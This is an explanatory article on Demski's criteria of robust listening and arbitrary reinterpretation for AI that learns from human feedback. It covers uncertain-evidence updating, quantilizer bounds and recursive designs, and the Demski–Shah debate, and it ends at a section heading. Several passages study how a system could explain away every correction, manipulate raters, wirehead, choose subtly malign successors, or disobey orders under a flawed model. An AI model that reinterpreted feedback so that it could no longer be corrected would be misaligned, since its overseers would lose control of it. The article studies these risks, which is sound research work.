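# Robust listening and arbitrary reinterpretation: can an AI reinterpret all human feedback without becoming able to ignore it?

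## Learning from feedback that may be wrong

Robust listening and arbitrary reinterpretation are two requirements for AI systems that learn from people how to behave. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set them out in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), a post on the Alignment Forum. Robust listening means that people can always correct the system, and arbitrary reinterpretation means that the system may interpret any piece of feedback non-literally. Both come from the worry that people will sometimes teach a system the wrong thing.

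Feedback here means anything people give a learning system to tell it how to act or think, such as labels, ratings, instructions and comments on its reasoning. Developers rely on it because nobody can write down everything a general-purpose system should do. In value learning, they instead try to have the system infer what people want. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and the system is trained to score well with that model.

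Training of this kind needs a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the system is doing. A spam filter's loss might count the messages it files wrongly. Training adjusts the system in small steps to bring the score down, so whoever chooses the formula decides what counts as doing well.

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs. The learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called its prior, and multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

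P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the simple form of the rule. The learner first raises the probability of the evidence to 1, which means it has no doubt about what it observed. When the evidence is feedback from people, the learner often should have some doubt.

### The agenda and its example

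Demski took up that problem in November 2020 in *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how a machine could learn correct behaviour, in roughly the everyday sense of "should". He distinguishes this from value learning, arguing that norms come out of a complicated negotiation between people, so we should not assume that they maximise any set of values. He starts from the premise that no type of feedback deserves complete trust, since teachers make mistakes, demonstrations go wrong, and dictionaries contain spelling errors.

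Demski's main example is how people learn a language. A child hears speakers make mistakes and later reads text with typos, yet still learns to tell mistakes from correct usage. Common usage includes common errors, and competent speakers can usually, but not always, say whether a sentence is right. Grammar books give rules that hold in most cases, but linguists have struggled for years to complete them, and children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them a rule. Together, these sources provide a lot of information about correct English without quite defining it, and nearly everyone learns it. A system that only imitated its teachers would copy their errors. Demski wants one that could surpass its teachers by standards the teachers themselves accept, as a writer with immaculate spelling does.

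Jérémy (2021), who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, disputed the example. He argued that language has no single correct usage, since journalism and fiction follow different standards and the people who lay down rules of usage often have a social or political aim. In his view, better-than-human performance therefore makes sense for syntax and grammar, but much less for creativity. This is a fair objection to the idea that one ideal standard lies behind all the feedback. It barely weakens the claim that the feedback is unreliable, and the review calls the concerns about uncertain feedback valid.

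### Giving feedback less weight

An AI can allow for bad feedback by giving it less weight. Demski calls this uncertain feedback and takes two techniques for it from probability theory.

A Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, moves the learner to a stated probability short of certainty. In Demski's example, a teacher labels an image as 90% cat, 9% dog, and 1% spread over other things, rather than simply as a cat. Later evidence can then persuade the learner that the label was wrong, whereas ordinary updating can never lower a probability of 100%. To see what the label implies for another question, the learner works out its answer assuming a cat, then assuming a dog, and so on, and averages these answers using the stated probabilities as weights.

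Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, requires less of the teacher, who states only which way the evidence points and how strongly. The learner combines this with its prior beliefs using Bayes' rule.

The two can give very different answers. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, works through a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. A clear positive result puts the probability of disease at about 15%, and a clear negative at about 0.1%. Now suppose somebody reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it was positive. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average:

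0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1% ≈ 12%

Under virtual evidence, "80% sure" means that the observation is four times as likely if the test result is positive as if it is negative. Only about 6% of all tests come out positive, so the observation raises the probability that this one was positive to about 20%, and the probability of disease to about 3%.

Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's method also require the person giving feedback to know different things. In a formulation by Chan and Darwiche that Jacobs quotes, Jeffrey's rule needs the effect that the evidence has on beliefs once the learner accepts it, which depends on the learner's earlier beliefs as well as on the evidence. Pearl's method needs only the strength of the evidence. Demski prefers virtual evidence for much the same reason. With a Jeffrey update, the 90% must be correct, which he expects to be "a pretty big problem in practice". In remarks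 published with a talk he gave in June 2020, he also called virtual evidence much more intuitive, since a Bayesian balks at a belief that jumps to 90% without explanation. Jacobs also notes that the order in which evidence arrives can change the result of Jeffrey updates but not of virtual evidence.

Both techniques still require interpretation. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, imagine an experimenter who drops a ball and records a fall of 0.5 seconds, give or take 0.05. The margin may describe the true time, which calls for Jeffrey's rule, or the error in a measurement of 0.5 seconds, which calls for virtual evidence. Their experiments showed that the wrong choice can lead to vastly different conclusions. When a teacher marks a label "80% sure", a machine has to resolve the same ambiguity.

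### Changing what feedback means

As Demski describes them, Jeffrey updates and virtual evidence change how much a piece of feedback counts, but not whether it counts for or against something. A "bad" given little weight still counts slightly against the thing it describes. The agenda has a separate criterion, reinterpretable feedback, for cases where the person meant something else or a whole class of feedback is faulty. This criterion requires rich hypotheses about what the feedback means.

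Suppose a person's ratings are worse right before lunch. Discounting all their ratings equally would waste the good ones, so the system has to work out when the ratings go wrong, and preferably how. In the comments under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski brings up the story that judges are harsher right before lunch. He argues that ordinary learning from human preferences would miss this kind of bias, even though people agree that it is an error.

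Another of his cases concerns categories that turn out to be unsound. People might label many foods as fruit or vegetable, and the system might later decide that the distinction is useful in neither taxonomy nor cooking. It should keep the labels, because they still hold information about the foods. The same applies to grammar lessons if the system finds that the grammatical categories are less solid than the teacher claimed.

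People also use words loosely. "Weird" often means "unusual" and sometimes means "bad", and people who say they don't understand something often mean they don't endorse it. Demski therefore wants the system to hold "a cloud of possible interpretations" for each piece of feedback, and to learn a mapping from what people say to what they mean. He regards this mapping as the general solution to the other cases too.

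A more recent proposal shows how demanding even a narrow version is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a robot hand that sits in front of a ball, so that an evaluator thinks it has grasped the ball and gives positive feedback. The paper proposes crediting the approval to the grasp the evaluator believed in, rather than to what the hand did. It models a belief about the AI's behaviour as a list of feature strengths, and proves that the feedback stops being ambiguous under a certain completeness condition. But the reinterpretation can only be as accurate as the model of the person, and the paper concedes that nobody can model people's beliefs precisely, since nobody has an explicit list of the features that people use.

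### Why no fixed loss function remains

A literal reading of feedback applies a fixed rule. For example, each thumbs-down might add one point to the loss, regardless of who gave it or what they meant. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but it gives training a definite quantity to reduce.

If the system learns what a thumbs-down means, the score is no longer fixed, because it depends on the system's current mapping from feedback to meaning, which changes as the system learns. To favor good mappings over bad ones, training needs a second loss function that scores mappings. The evidence for scoring them is more feedback, such as "by 'weird' I only meant unusual", and somebody or something has to interpret this feedback too.

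Demski describes the regress as a ladder. People could write the values down directly, but he expects anything they write to go wrong once a system optimises hard for it. They could instead have the system learn the values, but then they must specify how it should learn. A mistake there can lead the system to take control of its own reward signal, which is called wireheading, or to manipulate the people giving feedback. They could also have it learn how to learn values, but that requires yet another specification. In his account, each rung seems to gain something but still requires people to get a new formula right.

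A Bayesian might answer that meaning is just one more unknown to infer. Demski grants that, in pure Bayesian terms, a learner with the right prior has no special trouble learning without a fully reliable standard. But the prior then replaces the fixed formula as the thing people have to get right. One commenter on *Learning Normativity* proposed starting from the assumption that someone is trying to communicate, so that the system would try to infer why a person chose this message over another. Demski liked the idea but thought it was the wrong place to start, because the system could never get beyond a hard-coded model of communication. The commenter largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory of how a system would move past its initial model.

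This matters less if a fixed rule could be good enough. A commenter on the follow-up, who had reviewed both posts for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, thought one could be. The usual fixed rule, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes err. Demski accepted that it works pretty well for current systems, but objected that it treats the most probable action as the best one, which fails wherever errors are more common than correct choices. The commenter conceded that no fixed rule would work at every level of capability, but expected one to keep working well beyond human level. The commenter also pointed out that a system trained with a crude rule can still learn to interpret instructions more carefully than the rule does. They disagree mostly about how far ahead designers need to plan, and Demski's argument is strongest for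 systems far more capable than the people correcting them.

His own response to the ladder is a criterion he calls learning at all levels. Feedback should be able to improve the system's behaviour, its idea of what people value, its way of learning what they value, and so on, with no level fixed. An infinite stack of separate learners would be hopeless, so he wants a single learner to handle every level.

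He also asks for feedback on the reasoning process, because people can sometimes see that a method is bad without being able to fault any answer it has produced. He has manipulation in mind. A system might work from the theory that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates. This theory predicts the feedback accurately, but it implies that manipulated feedback is as good as any other. Feedback on the system's reasoning could count against the theory, even though ratings of its answers would not. The agenda's other criteria are that no loss function is perfect, that the levels share information, that no part of the system is exempt from feedback on its reasoning, and that the system generalises from such feedback.

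### Where the two criteria come from

Demski's November 2020 agenda lists reinterpretable feedback but does not mention robust listening or arbitrary reinterpretation. It ends with a trial design built from quantilizers, which are systems that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted set of options. Demski grades the design against his own list and calls its result on reinterpretable feedback "a big failing", because someone has to translate each piece of feedback into a change to the system. That translation is "fixed forever", whatever the system later learns about what people mean.

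The two criteria first appear in the follow-up, dated 2 December 2020, where Demski adds them under reinterpretable feedback as "clarifying criteria". Robust listening requires that "in some sense" the system should not be able to "entirely ignore" humans, so that people can correct it if it goes off course. Under this hedged wording, a system could set aside one remark and still count as listening if later remarks can correct it, but the definition does not specify how many remarks it may set aside, or for how long. Later in the post, Demski gives a stricter requirement, that the system should never reach a state in which it totally fails to respond to human feedback.

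Arbitrary reinterpretation has no such hedge. The system should be free to "entirely reinterpret feedback", guided by a detailed model of what people mean by it. Demski says this "stands in tension with Robust Listening", but he thinks the new design in the same post is a plausible way to achieve both.

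## Why the two criteria conflict

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski briefly explains that the two criteria are in tension because a system with an arbitrary model of what feedback means "can ignore anything".

1. A system that may hold any model of what people mean can explain away any single piece of feedback.
2. Nothing in that freedom stops it from explaining away every piece.
3. It can therefore ignore people altogether, which robust listening forbids.

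If a person writes "that plan was bad", the system can suppose that they were joking or had misread the plan. Being able to explain away any one piece of feedback does not by itself let the system explain away all of it, just as an employee who can take any particular day off may not be able to take every day off. The system can explain away all the feedback because a single hypothesis can cover it. "This person objects to everything" explains the thousandth objection as well as the first. People cannot prevent this by explaining themselves, since "I really did mean stop" is more feedback, which the system may also reinterpret.

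A system that is free to reinterpret all feedback could learn to ignore it, but it might still understand people well, as Demski hopes. He had already warned in *Learning Normativity* that a system which judges its own reasoning could arrive at "malign reinterpretations" of feedback. He therefore wanted it to start out benign, with simple generalisations that people trust. In the comments under the later post, he gives the example of a self-aggrandising pattern of thought that pointedly ignores any feedback against itself. Arbitrary reinterpretation does not rule out this pattern.

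### What counts as listening

How serious the conflict is depends on what robust listening requires. Demski's wording is loose enough to fit three different requirements.

One reading of robust listening is that every piece of feedback must change what the system does. This contradicts arbitrary reinterpretation, because a system that correctly takes a remark for a slip of the tongue should be able to carry on as before. It would also be a poor safety requirement, because a system could meet it by doing more of whatever people complained about.

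Another possible requirement is that some feedback would always correct the system. Particular remarks may fail, as long as people could say or do something else that works. A system that meets this requirement can still reinterpret any given remark, but it cannot explain away everything people might say or do. In practice, people also have to be able to think of the feedback that works.

The weakest requirement is that the system never reaches a state where feedback as a whole has no effect. Any effect is enough, so a system could meet this requirement by accepting every comment on the layout of its documents and none on its goals.

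Demski's words support the last two. His first definition requires that people can correct the system, so some correction must work. His later definition requires only that feedback keep some effect. He also worries that a partly trained version of his design could "easily stop listening" on important matters where it is sure that people are mistaken. That worry makes sense only if people need to be able to correct the system, since a system that stopped listening on those matters could still respond on small ones. He never requires every remark to change behaviour. At most, he describes a procedure under which the system does not "outright ignore any feedback", meaning that all feedback enters the scoring.

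So the two criteria contradict each other by definition only under a requirement that Demski does not impose. But a system that is free to reinterpret feedback is not guaranteed to remain correctable, and it can become uncorrectable through ordinary reasoning.

### An example with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A system thinks its plan has a 1% chance of being bad, and it asks a person about the plan several times. A reliable person says "stop" 90% of the time if the plan is bad and 10% of the time if it is good, and each answer is independent of the others.

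A literal reader assumes that the person is reliable. Each "stop" is then nine times as likely if the plan is bad as if it is good, so each one multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by nine. Those odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 729 to 99 after three objections, a probability of 88%.

A suspicious system is less sure about the person. It gives 50% to the person being reliable and 50% to the person saying "stop" whatever the truth. After *n* objections, it compares these two quantities:

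plan bad: 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.5)

plan good: 0.99 × (0.5 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.5)

The probability that the plan is bad is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two. For comparison, a third system doubts the person just as much, but assumes that an unreliable person says "stop" half the time at random. In its formulas, 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ replaces the 0.5 after each plus sign.

| Objections in a row | Literal reader | Suspects the person always says "stop" | Suspects the person answers at random |
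|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 45% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.3% | 78% |

The system that at first treats the answers as probably random will eventually drop that theory if the person keeps objecting. A person answering at random would object ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time, whereas a reliable person faced with a bad plan would do so 35% of the time.

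The system that allows for a constant objector never goes above about 1.8%, however many objections come. Somebody who always says "stop" would produce ten objections with certainty, so no other hypothesis can predict them better. After three objections the system assigns a 99% probability to dealing with such a person, and further objections raise that probability. The problem comes from including a hypothesis that predicts every objection, since doubt about the person is not enough to cause it.

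The starting weight also matters a great deal. If the system gave the constant objector a starting probability of one in a million instead of one in two, it would reach 88% after three objections, just like the literal reader. It would fall back to about 1% only after about 150 consecutive objections, because a reliable person would almost certainly have made at least one mistake by then.

People could also correct the suspicious system by approving a different plan. A constant objector would never say "fine", so one "fine" rules out that hypothesis, and the three objections then count in full. The system is correctable in this sense, although few people would think of praising one plan in order to stop another. But under arbitrary reinterpretation, the system may also consider that the person says "stop" to this plan and "fine" to the others regardless of the truth, and the approval does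 not rule out this hypothesis. Every pattern of feedback fits some hypothesis in which the plan is not bad. People are protected only if the system gives such hypotheses very little weight, and arbitrary reinterpretation sets no limit on that weight.

Now suppose the person really does say "stop" to everything, perhaps because they are nervous or the button is stuck. The objections then contain no information about the plan, so the probability that it is bad is still 1%. The literal reader wrongly reaches 88% after three objections. It would do the same for every other plan, so it would reject 99 good plans for each bad one. The suspicious system is nearly right. Both systems receive the same three objections whether or not the person is reliable, so they need other information about the person to tell which case they are in.

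### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

Taking people literally also has a downside in a more general model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot an order at each step. The robot can follow the order or take another action. The person and the robot want the same result, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters. The person's orders follow Boltzmann rationality, so some of them are mistakes. The robot estimates the person's preferences from the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

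The researchers compared this robot with one that always obeys. They measured obedience (the probability that the robot follows an order) and autonomy advantage (the extra reward it can expect from using its own judgement). They proved that a robot reasoning optimally from a correct model never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and that it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. All of the gain comes from disobedience, because when the robot follows an order it gets the same reward as the obedient robot.

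In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the advantage rose towards its maximum while obedience fell. Eventually the robot followed an order only when it was already the best action. This is close to what AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. Less rational people stood to gain more in the long run, but the robot learned from them more slowly because their orders were noisier.

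These gains depend on the robot having the right model. When its model left out features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. It obeyed more than it would have with the correct model when irrelevant features were included, but still outperformed a blindly obedient robot.

An example from the paper shows why missing features are so harmful. A robot can choose between three actions, each described by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighting of the features makes the middle action the single best one. If the person orders the middle action for a reason that the robot's features do not capture, the robot will not carry out the order, however often the person repeats it.

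The suspicious system in the "stop" example attributed a correct instruction to human error because it had a too convenient hypothesis about how people make mistakes. The robot here does the same because it lacks a hypothesis about what people might want. Arbitrary reinterpretation lets a system enrich its models of both, which can make it more likely to listen in the case of wants and less likely in the case of mistakes.

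Milli and colleagues also studied what happens when the robot misjudges how rational the person is. The optimal robot weighs orders against its prior beliefs, so if it wrongly thinks the person acts almost at random, those beliefs can outweigh the orders. A simpler robot uses maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make the orders so far most probable and ignoring the prior. The assumed level of rationality then doesn't affect its actions. This robot also follows the person's first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order best, which the paper describes as giving people "the benefit of the doubt".

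The researchers turned this property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often its own method, applied to a single order, would have led it to follow that order. This should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and just as well when none were.

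This combines the two criteria in a modest way, by letting the robot depart from its orders only if its model passes a check. But the check tests for one particular error, and the simulated people made mistakes according to a known formula. Each step was also independent of the last, so the robot could not influence later orders. The paper recommends that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

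### Does interpretation have to be learnable without limit?

The robots in these experiments interpret orders using a method people chose in advance. Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, told Demski in a comment that a fixed rule like this could be good enough. If he is right, designers can drop arbitrary reinterpretation from the training process, and much of the conflict disappears. The system could not use its own reasoning to change the training rule, so feedback would keep changing the system as long as people kept training it.

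Shah thought a crude training rule could still produce a model that interprets language carefully, and he cited a project that trained a model to write summaries from human feedback. The project used Boltzmann rationality, but he thought the same approach could train GPT-3, a large language model of the time, to interpret instructions pragmatically. A model that had learned this skill could also apply it to comments about earlier comments, much as human brains reuse similar heuristics. Shah considered it a harder question whether the network had learned the concept people intended.

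He also denied that a method has to work forever. He would rather developers be able to notice when a method is failing, fix it and carry on. For example, they could list acceptable situations, have the system fall back on a safe policy everywhere else, and extend the list as they gained confidence. If the method failed to keep up, the system would be unable to finish some tasks, which is much better than ignoring people. Shah accepted that this plan requires developers to be able to fix the problem when it appears, so it would fail with a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist them.

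Demski expected any fixed interpretation to "somehow fall apart" under a powerful enough intelligence. Shah had conceded this for arbitrarily powerful systems, so they argued about systems that are merely much better than people. Demski pointed out that a method suited to a system with five times human intelligence only helps if developers know their system is at that level. He took GPT-3's ability to imitate many different people, which in a sense no single person can match, as a sign that it was smarter than it appeared. He also worried that a system slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could do subtle damage, such as by steering alignment research in particular directions.

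Shah replied that developers could inspect the system's thinking, test it in hypothetical situations, and use earlier versions to help them understand later ones. He expected any harmful tendency that survived these checks to have little effect. Demski doubted that earlier versions could help developers understand a new one if it turned out to be more capable than expected.

They also disagreed about what people could contribute. Shah asked what use it would be to handle high levels of feedback (feedback about feedback about feedback, and so on) if people could never give any. Demski wanted the system to reason as though it had received the feedback people would have given with more working memory, provided that people would regard those with more working memory as better reasoners. This would allow very free reinterpretation, since the system would be responding to feedback that nobody had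 given.

Demski's warning matters most once developers can no longer measure what a system can do or retrain it when it goes wrong. But a system that learns how to interpret feedback is not clearly safer then, because it also needs a good starting point. Shah objected that the first few pieces of feedback might lock in a bad way of interpreting the rest. Demski defended learning at every level partly as a goal worth aiming for. He thought it was necessary only if nobody finds a real solution at some fixed level, and said he was more interested in whether it would be sufficient.

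Jérémy raised a different doubt in the review of the agenda. The system has to use feedback to learn what feedback means. If no feedback is fully trustworthy, Jérémy argues, this "seems like a restatement" of the problem of specifying what people want. In the "stop" example, the suspicious system needs to find out whether the person always objects, but it can doubt any answer the person gives.

The review raises similar doubts about using a single learner for every level. A principle such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, might help at every level, but the system would then need feedback on how it applies the principle. A system that accepts feedback on its own reasoning would depend heavily on its initial prior, and two such systems might reach different conclusions about the same people. The review does not describe this as a failure of the agenda, which was meant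 to set out open problems.

The objection is right that untrusted feedback cannot determine its own meaning, but a system can still learn something from it. Children learn what words mean from speakers who make mistakes, and in the "stop" example a single "fine" was enough to rule out the constant objector. Whether it also ruled out the more elaborate explanations depended on how much weight the system gave them before anyone spoke.

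## Proposals for meeting both criteria

Demski's second design, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, uses a literal reading of feedback to select the first generation of AI systems, which then interpret the same feedback to select the next generation. A quantilizer makes each selection, so the design is only as safe as a long series of quantilizers.

### Quantilizers and their risk bound

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The most profitable plan might well cause one. A quantilizer instead starts from a safe distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is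 to take them. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule. An option with probability D under the safe distribution gets probability D/q if it is in the top fraction, and zero if it is below. An option on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If catastrophic options have a total probability of *c* under the safe distribution, it follows that:

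risk of catastrophe ≤ c/q

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and one is catastrophic, so c = 0.001. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. At worst, the catastrophic plan is among them, and the risk is 1 in 100, or 0.001/0.1. This holds even if the scores are badly wrong, because ranking the catastrophic plan first does not make it likelier to be picked than the other 99. Demski chose quantilizers for this reason, since he wanted a method that does not rely fully on its own scores. The drawback is weaker optimisation, which becomes more severe as q rises, and at q = 1 the system only imitates the safe distribution. Once q is as small as c, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the risk.

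The bound also depends on people finding a distribution that really is safe. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a bad sign for a design that uses them repeatedly.

Carey examined when quantilizers help in practice. In theory, they offer the best guarantee when the score may greatly overstate how good an option is but cannot understate it by much. Otherwise, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has the better guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move ahead, and the fully optimised robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimised systems in all three games, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other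 two, including a pinball game that was the only case with a theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximate a true quantilizer, so they may fall short of the theoretical guarantees.

### The second model, step by step

In Demski's design, the options are themselves AI systems, which he calls question-answering systems (QASs). People can ask a QAS an ordinary question, but they can also ask it for a way to score other QASs, or for a safe distribution of QASs to choose from. The process has five steps:

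1. People supply a safe distribution of QASs and a loss function that reads feedback literally. For example, it might turn explicit ratings into a number and ignore written comments and context.
2. A quantilizer uses these to select the first generation of QASs.
3. Two QASs come from independent branches of the process. One supplies a scoring method and the other a safe distribution.
4. A quantilizer uses these to select the next generation.
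5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until another round changes nothing.

Because the branches are independent, no QAS scores itself. Demski leaves open how to set *q*. It could stay fixed, or a third QAS could set it.

The feedback includes many examples of people answering questions, which give the QASs most of their general knowledge. It also includes people's verdicts on QASs, reached by inspecting their code or watching them run, so that later QASs can learn to make such verdicts themselves. In this second design, people's feedback applies directly to the starting systems, which fixes a flaw in Demski's first design, where people could judge those systems only by their later consequences. As he wrote in *Learning Normativity*, malign starting systems could choose innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and disappear before anyone noticed.

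All this assumes unlimited computing power. The practical version follows each round of selection with a training step, in which a model that needs less computing power learns to approximate the selected distribution. It resembles Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person with AI assistance makes the decisions in every round. Demski thinks keeping a person in this position may make a system easier to correct, but may also limit what it can do. In his own design, QASs take over the scoring after the first round.

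### Two pieces of feedback

In one invented example, a rater marks a correct answer about a drug dose as wrong, then writes, "Sorry, I misread the units." In another, people label a QAS "bad" because it dismisses complaints, and they strongly penalize any QAS that gives such systems high scores.

In round one, the literal loss function includes the mistaken mark but not the apology, so QASs that give the correct dose lose points. It also includes the penalties, so if these are strong enough, nearly all of the first generation will take complaints seriously, though some will have the dose wrong.

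In round two, the scoring QAS can read the apology, so it concludes that the mark was a slip and stops deducting points for the correct dose. QASs that give this dose can now win if the other QAS included some of them in its safe distribution. The scoring QAS also has to interpret the penalties for dismissing complaints. It might correctly decide that they do not forbid accepting a rater's own apology. But it might also decide that people meant to penalize dismissing only justified complaints, and leave each QAS to judge which complaints are justified.

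Later rounds can spread either interpretation. The penalties stay in force if each generation prefers scorers that take complaints seriously, but a generation that accepts the exception for unjustified complaints may choose successors that use it more and more freely.

Demski argues that the design meets both criteria. Direct feedback always shapes the first round, where the system has to obey it naively. People can also penalise QASs that fail to punish bad ones, QASs that fail to punish those, and so on, so he concludes that their feedback fully controls the outcome. Later QASs can interpret each piece of feedback with a rich model of what people meant, so the final result depends entirely on a literal reading of the feedback and is also entirely the product of a more careful one.

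This shows that the outcome depends on people's feedback, but not that any given correction survives the later rounds. Demski does not distinguish the two. The penalties for dismissing complaints select the first generation, but a scorer from that generation can still explain them away. The outcome then depends on the penalties, because it would have been different without them, but people have not obtained the correction they wanted. Dependence alone meets only the weakest reading of robust listening, which requires that feedback have some effect.

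Suppose, for illustration, that each round has a 99% chance of keeping the penalties and that lost penalties never return. After 100 rounds, the chance that they are still in force is only 37%. If each later QAS instead has a 50% chance of restoring lost penalties, the long-run chance that they are in force is 98%. This would be true even if the first generation had lacked the penalties, so the protection then comes from how later QASs read the feedback rather than from the literal first round.

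In the comments, Demski adds that the initial loss function should favour QASs whose own scoring methods are fairly similar to it. This would help corrections survive but limit arbitrary reinterpretation, since scoring methods close to the literal one cannot depart far from literal readings. The balance between the two criteria then depends on how much similarity is required, and Demski gives no way to set that amount.

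### Does the order of feedback matter?

Any system that learns how to interpret feedback faces a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback could lock in a bad interpretation, which was Shah's worry. If the order does not matter, Shah argued, the system cannot improve its interpretation over time, at least not consistently.

Suppose early feedback leads a system to conclude that one rater is always joking. The rater later sends a serious warning, and the system takes it for another joke. If the warning had come first, the system might have taken the rater seriously.

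Demski replied that developers could restart training whenever new feedback arrives, using all the feedback collected so far. The literal loss function would be applied to all of it to select the first generation, that generation would reinterpret all of it to select the second, and so on. In the example, the warning would count at face value in the first round, together with the feedback that had made the rater look like a joker. The order in which feedback arrived would not matter, but the interpretation would still improve from round to round.

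He admitted that restarting every time would be intractable in practice. He offered it as a "proof-of-concept" to show that designers don't have to choose between the two, and as an ideal for practical systems to approximate. One way to approximate it might be to teach the system to aim for the result a restart would give. But people would have to teach this early, before the system settled on a bad interpretation, so Shah's concern about early feedback would still apply.

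Shah asked again whether the first few pieces of feedback would determine the first generation and lock in a bad interpretation. Demski fully agreed that they would in the system in his post, but said they would not in the version that restarts. Shah still did not see why, and suspected a deeper misunderstanding about the exact proposal that would take pseudocode to find. Shah did not think writing it was worth the effort, Demski accepted that, and the exchange ended.

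Demski is right about the order in which feedback arrives, since a pool of feedback has no order. But restarting does not protect the system if too much of the feedback in the pool is bad. If most of the feedback wrongly suggests that the rater is joking, the first generation may learn this from the pool as a whole, and later generations may build on it. Restarting also requires people to keep the power to retrain the system, and a system that has stopped listening might not let them.

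Demski thought that his practical version, without restarts, put robust listening "at serious risk". People would add feedback between rounds as they saw what the system was doing. He expected the rounds to produce nonsense if they started with very little feedback. A moderate amount could put the system on the right track, but carried a high risk of producing capable, malign systems. He expected reliably good results only if there was enough feedback to put the system in what he calls a basin of corrigibility. Developers should therefore add plenty of feedback and run few rounds early on, because a system that has gone through too many may stop listening. Nobody knows how many rounds are too many. Demski wanted an engineering solution to replace "haphazardly steering" the system in this way.

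### Repeated rounds and accumulating risk

By the end of the post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. His main worry was that the risk bound gets worse with each round. If c = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the risk of catastrophe after one round is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. If the next safe distribution is no safer than the QASs from round one, its c is 1%, and the bound after round two is 0.01/0.01, or 100%, which guarantees nothing.

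The argument for safety no longer holds at this point, though catastrophe is not certain. Demski hoped for a stronger argument, in which each generation of QASs is better than the last at recognising catastrophes and can avoid them. The total risk across rounds could then stay very small. But he could not show that the QASs would improve fast enough.

Random errors are another problem. A quantilizer picks at random on the assumption that a random pick from the safe distribution is mediocre at worst. In the recursive design, one poor scoring method can select a poor QAS, which supplies a poor scoring method or safe distribution to the next round. In the worst case, a single poor input always makes the output poor. If one in 1,000 first-generation QASs is poor, a QAS ten rounds later depends on 1,024 of them and, in this worst case, has a 64% chance of being poor. Later rounds can repair such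 errors only if the scoring methods and safe distributions are already good enough, and Demski thinks a starting distribution that meets this condition would be very hard to find.

He also argues that for each QAS that fits people's feedback well, there are many that fit it poorly but lead to other, equally coherent sets of values. Selecting the right kind requires a very small q. The wrong kinds would be catastrophic, so c could be larger than q, in which case the bound fails even in the first round. He adds that each round has to rebuild its picture of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, with no guarantee that the rounds are consistent with each other.

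In a comment, Demski suggested some repairs. The first safe distribution could consist of slightly changed versions of a QAS that people already trust, rather than random systems. Catastrophic changes would then only need to be rare among small changes. But "small" is hard to define, because a QAS with one altered answer might prefer successors with the opposite values. It would help to also check the answers of its successors, and of their successors, but each check makes it much harder to draw samples.

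Demski also proposed that each round should improve on the last, perhaps by halving the chance of catastrophe, and that the process should stop when it could no longer do this safely. If the first round has a 1% risk and each later round has half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2%. Demski had not worked out how the risk accumulates, and halving it each round is hard. With q = 0.01, a risk of 0.5% in round two requires a safe distribution with c = 0.00005. One of the QASs from round one has to propose this distribution, which must be 200 times safer than the bound for those QASs. Earlier QASs would also have to estimate the risk, and Demski warns that one bad estimate in the chain could itself be catastrophic.

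A more optimistic review from February 2024 compared Demski's design with two other frameworks for learning values when no fixed standard exists. It found his the most promising, partly because people can always add another round. This is a weak reason to expect the system to stay open to correction, since the process ends when another round would change nothing. After that, only new feedback could make a difference, which again raises the question of whether the system still listens. The review's ranking rests on argument, because a small experiment to compare the three frameworks was only planned. The review also found Demski's design hard to implement.

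### Doing without a literal reading

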